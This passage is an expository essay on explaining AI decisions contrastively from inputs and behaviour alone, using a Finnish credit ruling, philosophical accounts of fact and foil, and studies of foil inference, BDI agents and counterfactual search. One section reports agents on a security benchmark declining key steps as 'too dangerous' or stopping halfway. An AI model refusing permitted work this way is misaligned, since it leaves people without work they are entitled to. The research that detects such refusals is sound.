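# Explaining why an AI system chose, refused or did not act, using only its inputs and behaviour

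## Why-questions and what can be seen from outside a system

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" by citing a difference that accounts for the contrast. People often ask such questions about AI systems, such as why a program that scores loan applications rejected one it might have accepted, why a chatbot declined a request, or why an AI agent (a system that acts on its own through tools such as a web browser) never ran a check. A behavioural explanation answers them using only inputs, outputs and test results. Philosophers disagree about whether it can explain anything without describing the mechanism, meaning the internal parts and operations that turn an input into an output. But applicants, auditors and accident investigators mostly have to rely on outside evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers decide how much access third parties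 get, and often let them only send inputs to a model and read its outputs.

A credit refusal in Finland shows how much an explanation depends on the exact question. In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a thinly populated rural area, who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no payment defaults on record, so an outside scoring service rated him on his place of residence, sex, age and first language. The service gave each group points based on how common bad credit records were in that group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish-speaking Finns. When the man asked for a reason, the company first said it did not have to give one, then pointed to the statistical score. In March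 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled that the company had discriminated against him and prohibited the practice.

The company refused him rather than approving him because his points fell short of its criteria. Being a woman or being a Swedish speaker would each have been enough to make up the shortfall and get him the loan.

The answer to "why him rather than a similar applicant?" depends on the other applicant. If the other applicant is a woman of the same age and first language from the same village, the answer is his sex, but if it is a Swedish-speaking man from that village, the answer is his first language.

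Nobody at the company reviewed his own finances before refusing him because of how the company had set up its procedure, not because of his sex or language. The application did not ask about income and the company did not look into it, so a woman who passed the scoring would have had no review either. In response to a separate complaint about the same lender, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman found that the automatic processing took no account of an applicant's financial position. The EDPB's notice, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), adds that the online service fell under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which entitles people to ask for human intervention in automated decisions. That regulation began to apply only in May 2018, nearly three years after the refusal.

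The company replied that a statistical method produced the score. That answers none of the three questions, because the same method would also have scored the woman and the Swedish speaker.

### Fact, foil and the difference between them

The fact is what the system did, and the foil is the alternative the questioner compares it with. The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. In his example, Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why Smith developed it and Jones did not.

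Lipton arrived at this difference condition by rejecting two simpler ideas. The first is to explain the fact and add that it ruled out the foil. This fails because the fact may not rule out the foil, as Smith's illness did not protect Jones, and because the answer would be the same for every foil. The second idea, from David Lewis, is to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

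Bas van Fraassen replaced the single foil with a contrast class, a set of alternatives that the context of a question usually implies. Hunger may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he ate it rather than some other fruit.

Some contrastive why-questions have no answer because the cases being compared do not differ. For example, asking why Svea Ekonomi skipped an individual assessment when other lenders carried one out relies on a questionable premise. The Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman remarked that other creditors used similar scoring without an individual assessment, in a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Much of the work of answering a why-question is therefore finding out which alternative the questioner has in mind.

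Lipton admitted that the condition was too simple. He had no principled account of which absent event counts as the "corresponding" one. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, for example, but that absence is irrelevant. He also left open what to say when several differences separate fact from foil, as with the Finnish applicant, whose sex and language would each have changed the decision alone. And the condition applies easily only where two actual cases exist, as with Smith and Jones. "Why refused rather than approved?" concerns one man, and there is no approved version of him to compare.

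A close comparison case is easier to get for an AI system than for a patient. Lipton linked contrastive explanation to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. He wrote that the ideal comparison would be between Smith as he is and Smith as he would have been without the disease, with Jones only a substitute for the second. Lipton thought this ideal was out of reach, but an investigator studying a scoring program can come very close to it by submitting the same application again with one entry changed. Choosing which entry to change is harder, and a separate literature covers methods for finding an input change that reverses a decision.

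### What counts as outside evidence

For a credit score, the outside evidence begins with the application and the decision. Language models and agents leave more evidence, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's words), the list of tools the system could call, and action logs, which record what the system did and what came back. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask developers to keep even the errors that tools returned and the reasons for them, such as a paywall or a system that blocks bots. Published rules, such as lending criteria or usage policies, are also evidence, but they state what a system is supposed to do and are weak evidence of what it did. Query access, the ability to send inputs and observe outputs, lets an investigator produce new evidence in addition to collecting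 what already exists.

Weights (the numbers set during training), activations (the values a model computes between input and output) and source code describe a system's mechanism, so they don't count as what can be seen from outside it.

Auditors use different terms, borrowed from security testing, that do not exactly match this distinction. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as being able to design inputs, query a system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, and white-box access gives a full view, including weights and activations. The paper puts source code, documentation and training data in a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, class system prompts, logs and tool records as grey-box.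 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat the system prompt and the available tools as information a company discloses, separate from access to the model.

These schemes sort evidence by who can obtain it, or by what a company risks in releasing it. For explanation, it is more useful to sort evidence by whether it shows the system's inputs and outputs or the processing in between. A secret system prompt, for example, is still an input even though it is hard to obtain.

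An investigator's access to evidence affects which contrasts they can settle. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, the logs and the document store the assistant retrieves text from, so it can replay parts of the episode and look for a corrupted entry. The company that built the model can check for poisoned training data. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs and the results of its own queries, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect its conclusions to deserve less confidence. That seems right for the origin of the behaviour, but less clearly right for a narrow contrast, such as why the assistant recommended the product to one client and not to another, where a few well-chosen queries may be enough.

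Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and taxonomies disagree about how to classify this text. Charnock and colleagues list the raw reasoning text under black-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it under grey-box. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, count it among a model's outputs, along with its replies and tool calls. This last classification is better for explanation, because the model generates the reasoning text the same way it generates the answer, one piece of text after another, and a person can read it without access to the model's internals. It is easy to mistake the text for a view of the mechanism because it reads like a description of one. Ezell and colleagues find it useful for spotting false assumptions and stated plans, but warn that it does not always match the reasoning that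 leads to the answer.

Output probabilities are a borderline case between internal and outside evidence. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the system then picks one. One reason to call the probabilities internal is that they belong to the computation that precedes the output. Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box and point out that someone who analyses enough of them can work out details of the model's architecture. Yet anyone with query access can estimate many of the same probabilities by sending one prompt several hundred times and counting the answers. Published probabilities serve as outside evidence when they only save an investigator that work, but they become evidence about the mechanism when someone uses them to reconstruct the size of the model's layers.

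### Observing and intervening

An auditor with only records of past decisions can observe what a system did, but one with query access can also intervene by changing one factor while keeping the others fixed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the ability to examine a system's behaviour prospectively, without waiting for cases to arise, as a strength of black-box access.

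Comparing past decisions and resubmitting altered applications can give opposite answers about whether an input affected a decision. Imagine a lender whose score uses first language and ignores place of residence. It refuses 40 per cent of Finnish speakers and 10 per cent of Swedish speakers, wherever they live. Among its applicants, 90 per cent of those inland and half of those on the coast speak Finnish, and the rest speak Swedish. The records will show refusals for 37 per cent of inland applicants and 25 per cent of coastal ones, so a reader could conclude that an inland address counts against people. Resubmitting the inland applications with coastal addresses would change no decisions, while altering the language entry would change some. An analyst could also discover this from the records alone by comparing inland and coastal applicants who speak the same language, but only if the records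 include language and the analyst thinks to check it.

Intervention can only test the system as it is on the day of the test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers update models without announcing it, so a query sent after an incident may go to a different model from the one that caused it. To explain a particular past decision, an investigator needs the log to establish what happened and some assurance that the system has not changed since.

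### Wrong choices, refusals, failed attempts and omissions

So far, "refused" has described what the lender did. The scoring program did not refuse anything, since it completed its task and returned a low score. In discussions of language models, a refusal is an output that declines the request, and the foil is compliance. A wrong choice is an answer of the kind the user asked for, when a different answer would have been correct. In a failed attempt, the system tries to do the task but does not succeed. An omission occurs when the system does not take an action that was available, that someone expected or that a rule required.

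These distinctions can't be seen from a score alone. Dubois and colleagues ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges that require finding a hidden string of text, and got unexpectedly poor results. When they read the transcripts, they found that some agents had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few of these cases but missed refusals worded differently. They therefore had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four grades: earnest attempts, refusals followed by real progress, avoidance of the task without explicit refusal, and persistent refusal with no attempt. They kept the transcripts whole because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

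Each kind of outcome calls for different evidence. An error message such as "command not found" suggests that the system tried to act but lacked a tool. To distinguish refusal from inability, evaluators can give the same request to a version of the model without harmlessness training, which Charnock and colleagues list as a form of black-box access. If that version does the task, lack of skill probably does not explain why the ordinary version did not.

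Some cases change category as more evidence comes in. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history, but sometimes hits a cap on the number of requests and gives generic advice instead. This looks like an omission to the customer, but the log shows that the agent tried to look up the history and failed. The cap explains why the advice was generic rather than personal.

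Omissions are the hardest to establish from outputs, since an action that never took place leaves no trace. Nobody at Svea Ekonomi checked the applicant's income or his shoe size, but only the missing income check is worth explaining. Neither the application nor the decision shows why. The reason comes from a rule or expectation outside them, such as the one that FIN-FSA (2020), Finland's financial supervisor, repeated to the country's banks, which requires them to assess a borrower on adequate and verified information about income and other financial circumstances.

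## Identifying the alternative the questioner has in mind

Asked why he robbed banks, the American bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly replied, "that's where the money is". That is a good reason to rob banks rather than shops, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than earning an honest living. In the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's version, according to *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, on the blog Evolving Thoughts, the questioner is a priest. This makes the intended alternative easy to guess, because a priest is unlikely to be asking why Sutton chose banks over other targets.

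Sutton denied ever saying it. In his memoir, as quoted by Mikkelson on the fact-checking site Snopes, he gave a different answer: "Because I enjoyed it. I loved it." This does explain why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

With an AI system, the alternative the questioner has in mind also determines what an investigator should test. Suppose a travel assistant books a 7 a.m. train and the customer asks why. If she means "rather than a later train", the investigator can change the fares or departure times and run the request again. If she means "rather than a flight", the investigator can change the list of flights instead. If she means "rather than asking me first", the investigator should check the assistant's instructions on confirming purchases.

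### One case or two

In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), the computer scientist Tim Miller separates two kinds of contrastive question, "why P rather than Q?" and "why P but Q?". The first concerns a single case in which P happened and Q did not, while the second compares a case in which P happened with another in which Q happened. The Finnish loan applicant could ask why the lender refused him rather than approving him, or why it refused him but approved the woman next door.

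Miller defines the answers using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables together with functions that fix the value of some variables from the values of others. His example is a program that labels pictures of small animals by their features:

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
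| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program returns "Unknown" for any other combination.

Miller takes his definition of a cause from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A condition X = x causes an output if both are actually present, changing the value of X while certain other variables kept their actual values would have removed the output, and X contains nothing unnecessary. Having six legs and having four wings are therefore each a cause of the label "Bee".

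The answer to "why P rather than Q?" is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. The actual value x must be at least part of a cause of P, and the other value y must be part of what would cause Q in some hypothetical case that the model allows. Miller incorporates Lipton's difference condition by requiring the two values to differ. The pair must also cover every variable that meets these requirements. For "why Bee rather than Fly?" the answer is ⟨stinger = yes, stinger = no⟩ and ⟨wings = 4, wings = 2⟩. It omits the number of legs because bees and flies both have six.

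Miller also writes that someone who knows only the number of wings can give a satisfactory answer by pointing out that this animal has four and a fly would have two. The two labels do differ in this way, but the program returns the foil, "Fly", only if the stinger changes as well as the number of wings. A two-winged animal with a stinger matches no row of the table, so the program would label it "Unknown".

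In an answer ⟨x, y⟩ to "why P but Q?", x must be part of a cause of P in the first case and y part of a cause of Q in the second. Suppose the program returns "Unknown" for a spider that has lost a leg but labels an eight-legged spider correctly. The answer is ⟨legs = 7, legs = 8⟩. The eight-legged spider exists, so no one has to construct a hypothetical case. The definition also allows the two cases to come from different versions of a program, and then the answer may cite a changed function as well as a changed input. For example, a user might ask why a request that worked last week fails today.

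An explanation can be shorter than the full list of differences, because Miller leaves out what the questioner already knows. In another of his examples, a planning program chooses an action that serves goal 1 over one that serves goal 2, because goal 1 is set and goal 2 is not. If the questioner knows that goal 1 is set, it is enough to say that goal 2 is not.

All of this assumes that the explainer already knows the causal model. With the toy program, an outsider could reconstruct the table by submitting different combinations of legs, eyes and wings. A real image classifier takes pixels as input, so an outsider would first have to guess which features matter. Miller's definitions also take Q as given, but people who ask "why?" often don't state it.

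### How people and language models guess the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how listeners infer the alternative that a why-question leaves unstated. They wrote five short scenarios with three variations each. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The question could mean why Sally opened it instead of Frank, why she didn't leave it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. The background differs between variations. In one, both people want cooler air, and air conditioning would work better than the window. In another, only Frank wants cooler air, and the window would work better.

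The 200 participants, recruited online in the United States, each read all 15 vignettes, and each of four groups answered a different question. The first group chose what the questioner meant. The second, which did not know what Sally had done, chose what could happen next. The other two groups knew she had opened the window. One chose the alternative closest to what had happened, and the other chose what could have happened instead.

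Judgements about what could have happened instead best predicted which foil people chose. Across the 45 answer options, these judgements correlated at 0.82 with the share of people choosing each foil, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Besch and Gerstenberg also found that expectations formed before the event predicted individual choices worse than treating the three options as equally likely. They conclude that listeners work out the foil by considering what would seem surprising once the outcome is known. For example, learning that Sally opened the window suggests that she wanted cooler air herself, which makes the air conditioning a more natural alternative.

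The wording may account for some of the 0.82, because the question about what could have happened "instead" was very close to the question about the foil, where the options also used "instead". The experiment also gave people three ready-made foils in writing, whereas in speech, stress often shows which foil the speaker means, as in "why did *Sally* open the window?"

A chatbot asked a why-question has to make the same guess. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the vignettes to GPT-5.2, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, sampling 50 answers per question from each model. Llama's most common foil matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes, and GPT-5.2's did in 10. Mistral's did in 6. Qwen's did in 5, the average expected from random guessing among three options.

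The models' other judgements predicted their foils poorly. For GPT-5.2, judgements about what could have happened instead explained 37 per cent of the variation in foil choices, compared with 67 per cent for people. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three kinds of judgement predicted any model's foils better than treating the options as equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg take this to mean that the larger models make choices similar to people's but don't use the same reasoning.

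The data do not fully support that conclusion. A model sampled fifty times may give the same letter nearly every time where fifty people would split, and the statistical test penalises this heavily. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first. Still, the results show that a model can miss the intended foil even when given the options. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil.

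### Predicting what the person would have chosen

A decision-support tool often explains its advice before anyone asks, so there is no question to interpret. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) used a prediction of what a person would choose as the foil. They trained one model on an exercise expert's choices and another on the choices of online workers with no special training. The expert model's choice was the recommendation, and the foil was the other model's most likely human answer that differed from it.

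Participants had to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for instance, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its low intensity and that people often do it indoors in groups, as Natalie prefers. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates is better for flexibility.

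Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people and analysed the results of 628. Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. One group had no AI help and another got ordinary explanations. The other three got contrastive explanations, in which the foil was the predicted human choice, a random exercise, or the answer the participant had entered before seeing the advice.

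The final five tasks measured whether people had become better at choosing without help. After adjusting for the scores on the first five, the results were:

| Condition | Correct in the final tasks, without AI |
|---|---|
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% |
| Contrastive, participant's own answer as foil | 43% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

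The predicted foil beat the ordinary explanation by a modest but statistically significant 0.35 standard deviations. It did not make people more accurate while they had the AI's help. They got 56 per cent right with the predicted foil, compared with 58 per cent with ordinary explanations and 31 per cent with no AI. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation.

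These results support making a comparison more strongly than they support choosing the right foil. The difference between predicted and random foils was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues note that a random exercise was often a reasonable choice, which would narrow the gap. The participant's own answer should have been the ideal foil, but it did no better than the predicted one. Participants whose own answer was used as the foil also felt less competent and less free to decide for themselves, perhaps because the AI kept telling them why they were wrong.

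The experiment covered one kind of task and measured learning within a single session. The simulated AI gave wrong advice on four of the 14 tasks. The foil was also wrong on those four, so comparing the two answers could not lead anyone to the right one. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20 per cent, but only from the groups with AI help, which may make those groups' results look better compared with the group that had none. The exclusion does not affect the comparison between predicted foils and ordinary explanations.

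The test scores measure what people learned about exercise, not whether they understood why the AI made its choice. The explanations also relied on more than the AI's behaviour. The researchers predicted the foil using only records of what people had chosen, which an outsider could collect, but they found the difference between fact and foil by reading the expert model's weights. Someone with only query access would have to change Natalie's goals or preferences and see when the recommendation switched.

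### The foil as a filter on reasons

Programmers write the possible reasons of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent into it as goals, ways of achieving each goal, and the conditions under which each way is available. These form a tree, with the overall goal at the top and individual actions at the bottom. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) generates an explanation by collecting the reasons for an action from the tree and removing those that do not help explain why the agent did not choose the alternative the questioner has in mind.

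His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, decent free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good coffee from a shop if it has money. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it fetched its own card, it gives six reasons, including that it wanted kitchen coffee, that Ann was out and that it prefers the kitchen to the shop. Asked why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, it gives only two reasons, that its own card was available and that it prefers using its own. The other four would also have applied if it had borrowed a card.

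If the questioner names no foil, Winikoff's method finds every action the agent could have taken instead at the points where it had a choice, and keeps any reason that bears on at least one of them. This is cautious, but it gives a longer answer. A stated foil can make the explanation much shorter. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once full explanations grew beyond ten reasons.

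Winikoff tested how people reacted to explanations by describing a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone to online participants, with three scenarios for each. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing people who failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Median trust was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those given no explanation.

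An outside observer of the coffee agent would see its actions but not its tree. The observer could put Ann back in her office and run the task again to learn whether her absence made a difference. Preferences are harder to establish. An agent that always fetches its own card may prefer it, or may have no plan for borrowing one. If the agent borrowed a colleague's card after the observer took its own away, that would show borrowing had been a real alternative. For agents without a readable tree, Winikoff suggests building a graph of observed behaviour and using it to attribute beliefs and intentions to the agent. Other researchers have already done this for plain why-questions.

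### A true answer to the wrong contrast

Winikoff also showed all participants both kinds of explanation and asked which they preferred. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. A badly chosen foil may explain why they sometimes preferred the full explanation.

In one of the scenarios where it won, a pancake is ready to turn and the robot flips it with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." The software had compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, and the filter removed the pancake's being ready as a reason because both options required it. But someone asking why the robot flipped the pancake rather than leaving it to cook would need to know that it was ready. Winikoff considers this mismatch a plausible cause of the preference.

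The same thing seems to have happened with the drone. It had agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low, so it flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it flew there instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station. That is true, but most people would want to know why it flew away from the rescuer. The reason was the low battery, which the filter had dropped because it is a reason both for flying to the station and for charging there. The foil, charging, was at least included in the explanation, so a reader could see that it addressed a different question.

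Winikoff proposes letting users state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Further tests of the system would not reveal that an explanation had addressed the wrong foil. An investigator could take away the robot's spatula, see the robot toss the pancake instead and correctly conclude that the spatula had made the difference, but the user would still not know why the robot had flipped the pancake at that moment.

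## Finding an input change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If a program refuses a loan application, the investigator looks for a similar application that it would approve. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out a method that researchers still use as a baseline. In one of its examples, a lender refused someone with an income of £30,000 but would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

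### The nearest input with the other answer

The investigator first chooses the foil, then searches for an input that produces it and is as close as possible to the original, and finally reports the features that differ. For the search, Wachter and colleagues minimise the sum of two terms:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is a candidate replacement, f(x′) is the system's output for the candidate, and y′ is the foil. The first term is large when the candidate's output is far from the foil. The second is the distance between the two inputs. λ sets the weight of the first term, and the researchers raise it until the output is close enough to the foil.

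They measure distance by adding up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. For income, it is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the group's median income. Relative to this, a £5,000 change is small where incomes vary widely and large where most people earn about the same.

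Suppose a lender approves an application if 2 × income + savings − debt is at least 100, with all amounts in thousands. An applicant has an income of 40, savings of 10 and a debt of 20, so he scores 70 and the lender refuses him. The median absolute deviation (MAD) for income is 10.

| Change | New score | Decision | Distance if savings MAD is 15 | Distance if savings MAD is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
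| Income +15 | 100 | Approved | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Savings +30 | 100 | Approved | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Debt cleared | 90 | Refused | – | – |

If the savings MAD is 15, income is the nearer change and the explanation is that the applicant earned too little, but if it is 25, savings are nearer and the explanation is that he had saved too little. The explanation changes only because other people's savings differ, since the applicant, the rule and the decision are the same in both cases.

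The distance formula also affects how many features change. Raising his income by 7.5 and his savings by 15 would also get him the loan. With a savings MAD of 15, the distance for that change is 1.75, which is greater than for raising income alone. If the formula squared each scaled change before adding them, the nearest input with the same debt would raise his income by 9.6 and his savings by 10.8. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared version because it tends to change fewer features, which makes the answer easier to understand.

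They showed the effect on real data with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they asked what would have to differ for the network to predict an average grade. With unscaled squared distance, one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, and another would have needed −1.6. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a huge change in them added little to the distance. With the MAD formula, no one's grade-point average changed. The answers changed only the exam score for the three white students, but for the two black students they also changed the student's race to white.

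The same network produced all five predictions. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the input change found for a student includes race, the prediction for that student depended on race, but a change that leaves race out does not show that race was irrelevant.

### Searching with and without the system's internals

The definition of a counterfactual explanation doesn't refer to a system's internals. Anyone who can query the system can check whether a proposed explanation is valid by submitting the changed input, at least if the system always gives the same output for the same input.

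Wachter and colleagues used the network's internals to find their explanations, although the explanations themselves describe only inputs and behaviour. They searched with Adam, an algorithm normally used to train neural networks. Adam follows gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if each input changed slightly, and calculating these exactly requires the network's weights.

An outsider can search by trial and error. With the invented lender, she could resubmit the application with income raised by 1, 2, 4 and 8, which the lender refuses each time, and then by 16, which it approves. Trying 12, 14 and 15 then shows that 15 is the smallest whole-number increase that gets the loan, after eight queries in total. This works because extra income never counts against an applicant. But the search changes only one feature at a time, so it would miss that clearing the debt and earning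 5 more also gets the loan.

A method called growing spheres changes all the features together. It submits random inputs close to the original, then moves farther away until one produces the foil. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran it with 100 inputs per round and up to 200 rounds, so one explanation could take 20,000 queries. That is practical for an auditor with a copy of the program, but not for an applicant filling in a web form.

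Gradients can also be estimated from queries. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) does this by shifting the input slightly in 50 random directions, comparing the resulting scores, moving the input accordingly, and repeating this for 100 steps. This takes about 5,000 queries and needs a system that returns probabilities. If a lender's program returns only "approved" or "refused", most small shifts will leave the answer unchanged, and there will be no gradient to estimate.

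It is easier to show that a change reverses a decision than to show that it is the smallest change that does. One query can show that an income of 55 gets the loan, but no number of ordinary queries can rule out every closer combination of income, savings and debt. Someone who can read the lender's rule can use a little algebra to prove that no closer combination gets the loan.

### Reasons that consist of something missing

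Doctors often explain a diagnosis partly by what the patient does not have. Cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but without chills or sputum, flu is more likely. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to classifiers in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018). A pertinent negative is something absent from the input whose presence would have changed the output. In one of their examples, a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would have changed the classification to a 5.

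Their contrastive explanations method looks for the smallest addition δ that changes the class of an input x, by minimising

c · f(x, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The first term falls as another class's score overtakes the original class's. The next two keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. The last uses an autoencoder (AE), a separate network trained to compress and rebuild normal images. It rebuilds unnatural images badly, so this term steers the search away from them. The numbers c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

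When Dhurandhar and colleagues added the pertinent negatives to the original inputs and ran the classifiers again, the class changed every time on all three datasets. But their method does not let the questioner choose the foil. It moves to whichever other class is easiest to reach. In one test, a network had rated an invoice as medium risk. The method found that the invoice was closer to high risk than to low, so the pertinent negative was the vendor's absence from a list of forbidden parties. This explains why the rating was not high, but it does not help a vendor who wants to know why it was not low.

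The method also needs a definition of "absent". The 2018 version uses zero, which makes sense for the black background behind a handwritten digit but less sense for someone's age. In the 2019 version, Dhurandhar and colleagues give every feature a base value that stands for absence. Ideally the user supplies these values. Otherwise the method uses the median for numbers and the most common value for categories. A pertinent negative must be at least as far from the base values as the original input.

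This rule can distort the answer. Suppose the median income is 50 and the applicant earns 40. An income of 55 would get him the loan, but the rule excludes it because 55 is closer to the median than 40 is. The smallest increase it allows is to 60, so the explanation would be that he earned 20 too little instead of 15. If zero instead of the median stood for absence, the rule would allow 55.

The base values can also give "absent" an unintuitive meaning. In an example from a German credit dataset, the pertinent negatives for a rejected application were more money in the current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants, although most people would call the last two removals rather than additions.

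A finance expert reviewed 50 of this method's explanations and thought that 39 of the pertinent negatives would change the decision. The researchers tested all of the pertinent negatives and every one changed it, so expert approval is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to the system.

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, showed that finding a pertinent negative can be treated as finding a counterfactual. They look for the smallest change δ for which the classifier gives x + δ a chosen other class, which is the same as looking for the nearest input x′ = x + δ with that class. Their formula allows any change, including removals. If only additions count, every pertinent negative is still a counterfactual, but some counterfactuals are not pertinent negatives. For example, with zero as the base value, clearing a debt is a removal, so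 "if you had cleared your debt and earned 5 more" is a counterfactual but not a pertinent negative.

### Features that affect each other

The methods so far change some features and hold the others constant, but in real life one feature often affects another. Suppose a lender's program approves everyone with at least five years of work experience and never reads their age. Changing only the age on an application would not change the decision. But older people have had more time to work, so many people the program refuses at 25 would have got the loan at 35.

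Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, define two scores that count such indirect effects. Both compare a value x of some feature with another value x′, among people who share some characteristics k:

- The necessity score is the probability that someone with value x and a positive decision would have had a negative one with x′ instead: Pr(negative if X were x′ | X = x, positive, k).
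- The sufficiency score is the probability that someone with value x′ and a negative decision would have had a positive one with x instead: Pr(positive if X were x | X = x′, negative, k).

Suppose the lender approves 40 of every 100 applicants aged 25 and 90 of every 100 aged 35. Suppose also that being older never leaves anyone with less experience, and that the two groups do not differ in other ways that affect experience. Then 50 of the 60 refused 25-year-olds would have got the loan at 35, so the sufficiency score of being 35 rather than 25 is 83 per cent. Of the 90 approved 35-year-olds, 50 would not have got it at 25, so the necessity score is 56 per cent. Changing only the age on the form still has no effect.

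Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Experience was the entry on the form that led to the refusal, which is what an applicant might ask about. An auditor might ask instead whether the lender's policy disadvantages the young, and it does. Galhotra and colleagues consider this an advantage of their scores for auditing fairness. They cite an online shop whose prices depended on how close customers lived to rival stores. The pricing program did not use income, but people with lower incomes tended to live farther from those stores and paid more.

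You cannot learn how age affects experience by querying the lender's program. Galhotra and colleagues estimate the scores from past data, but they need to know in advance which features affect which. They can calculate the scores exactly if higher values of a feature never hurt an applicant and the data cover the right background features. Otherwise they can often only give a range. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, a 2024 paper on credit rating, instead tries to learn the links between features from the data.

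Anadiotis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, reran the experiments of Galhotra and colleagues and reproduced most of the results, with small differences in the numbers. This confirms that their software works as described, but not that they had the right links between features in their real datasets.

### Several valid answers

There are usually many ways to reverse a decision, and someone has to choose which to report. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show how a lender could abuse this choice. In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have approved her if she had been a man earning €28,000, or if she had been 31, with a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

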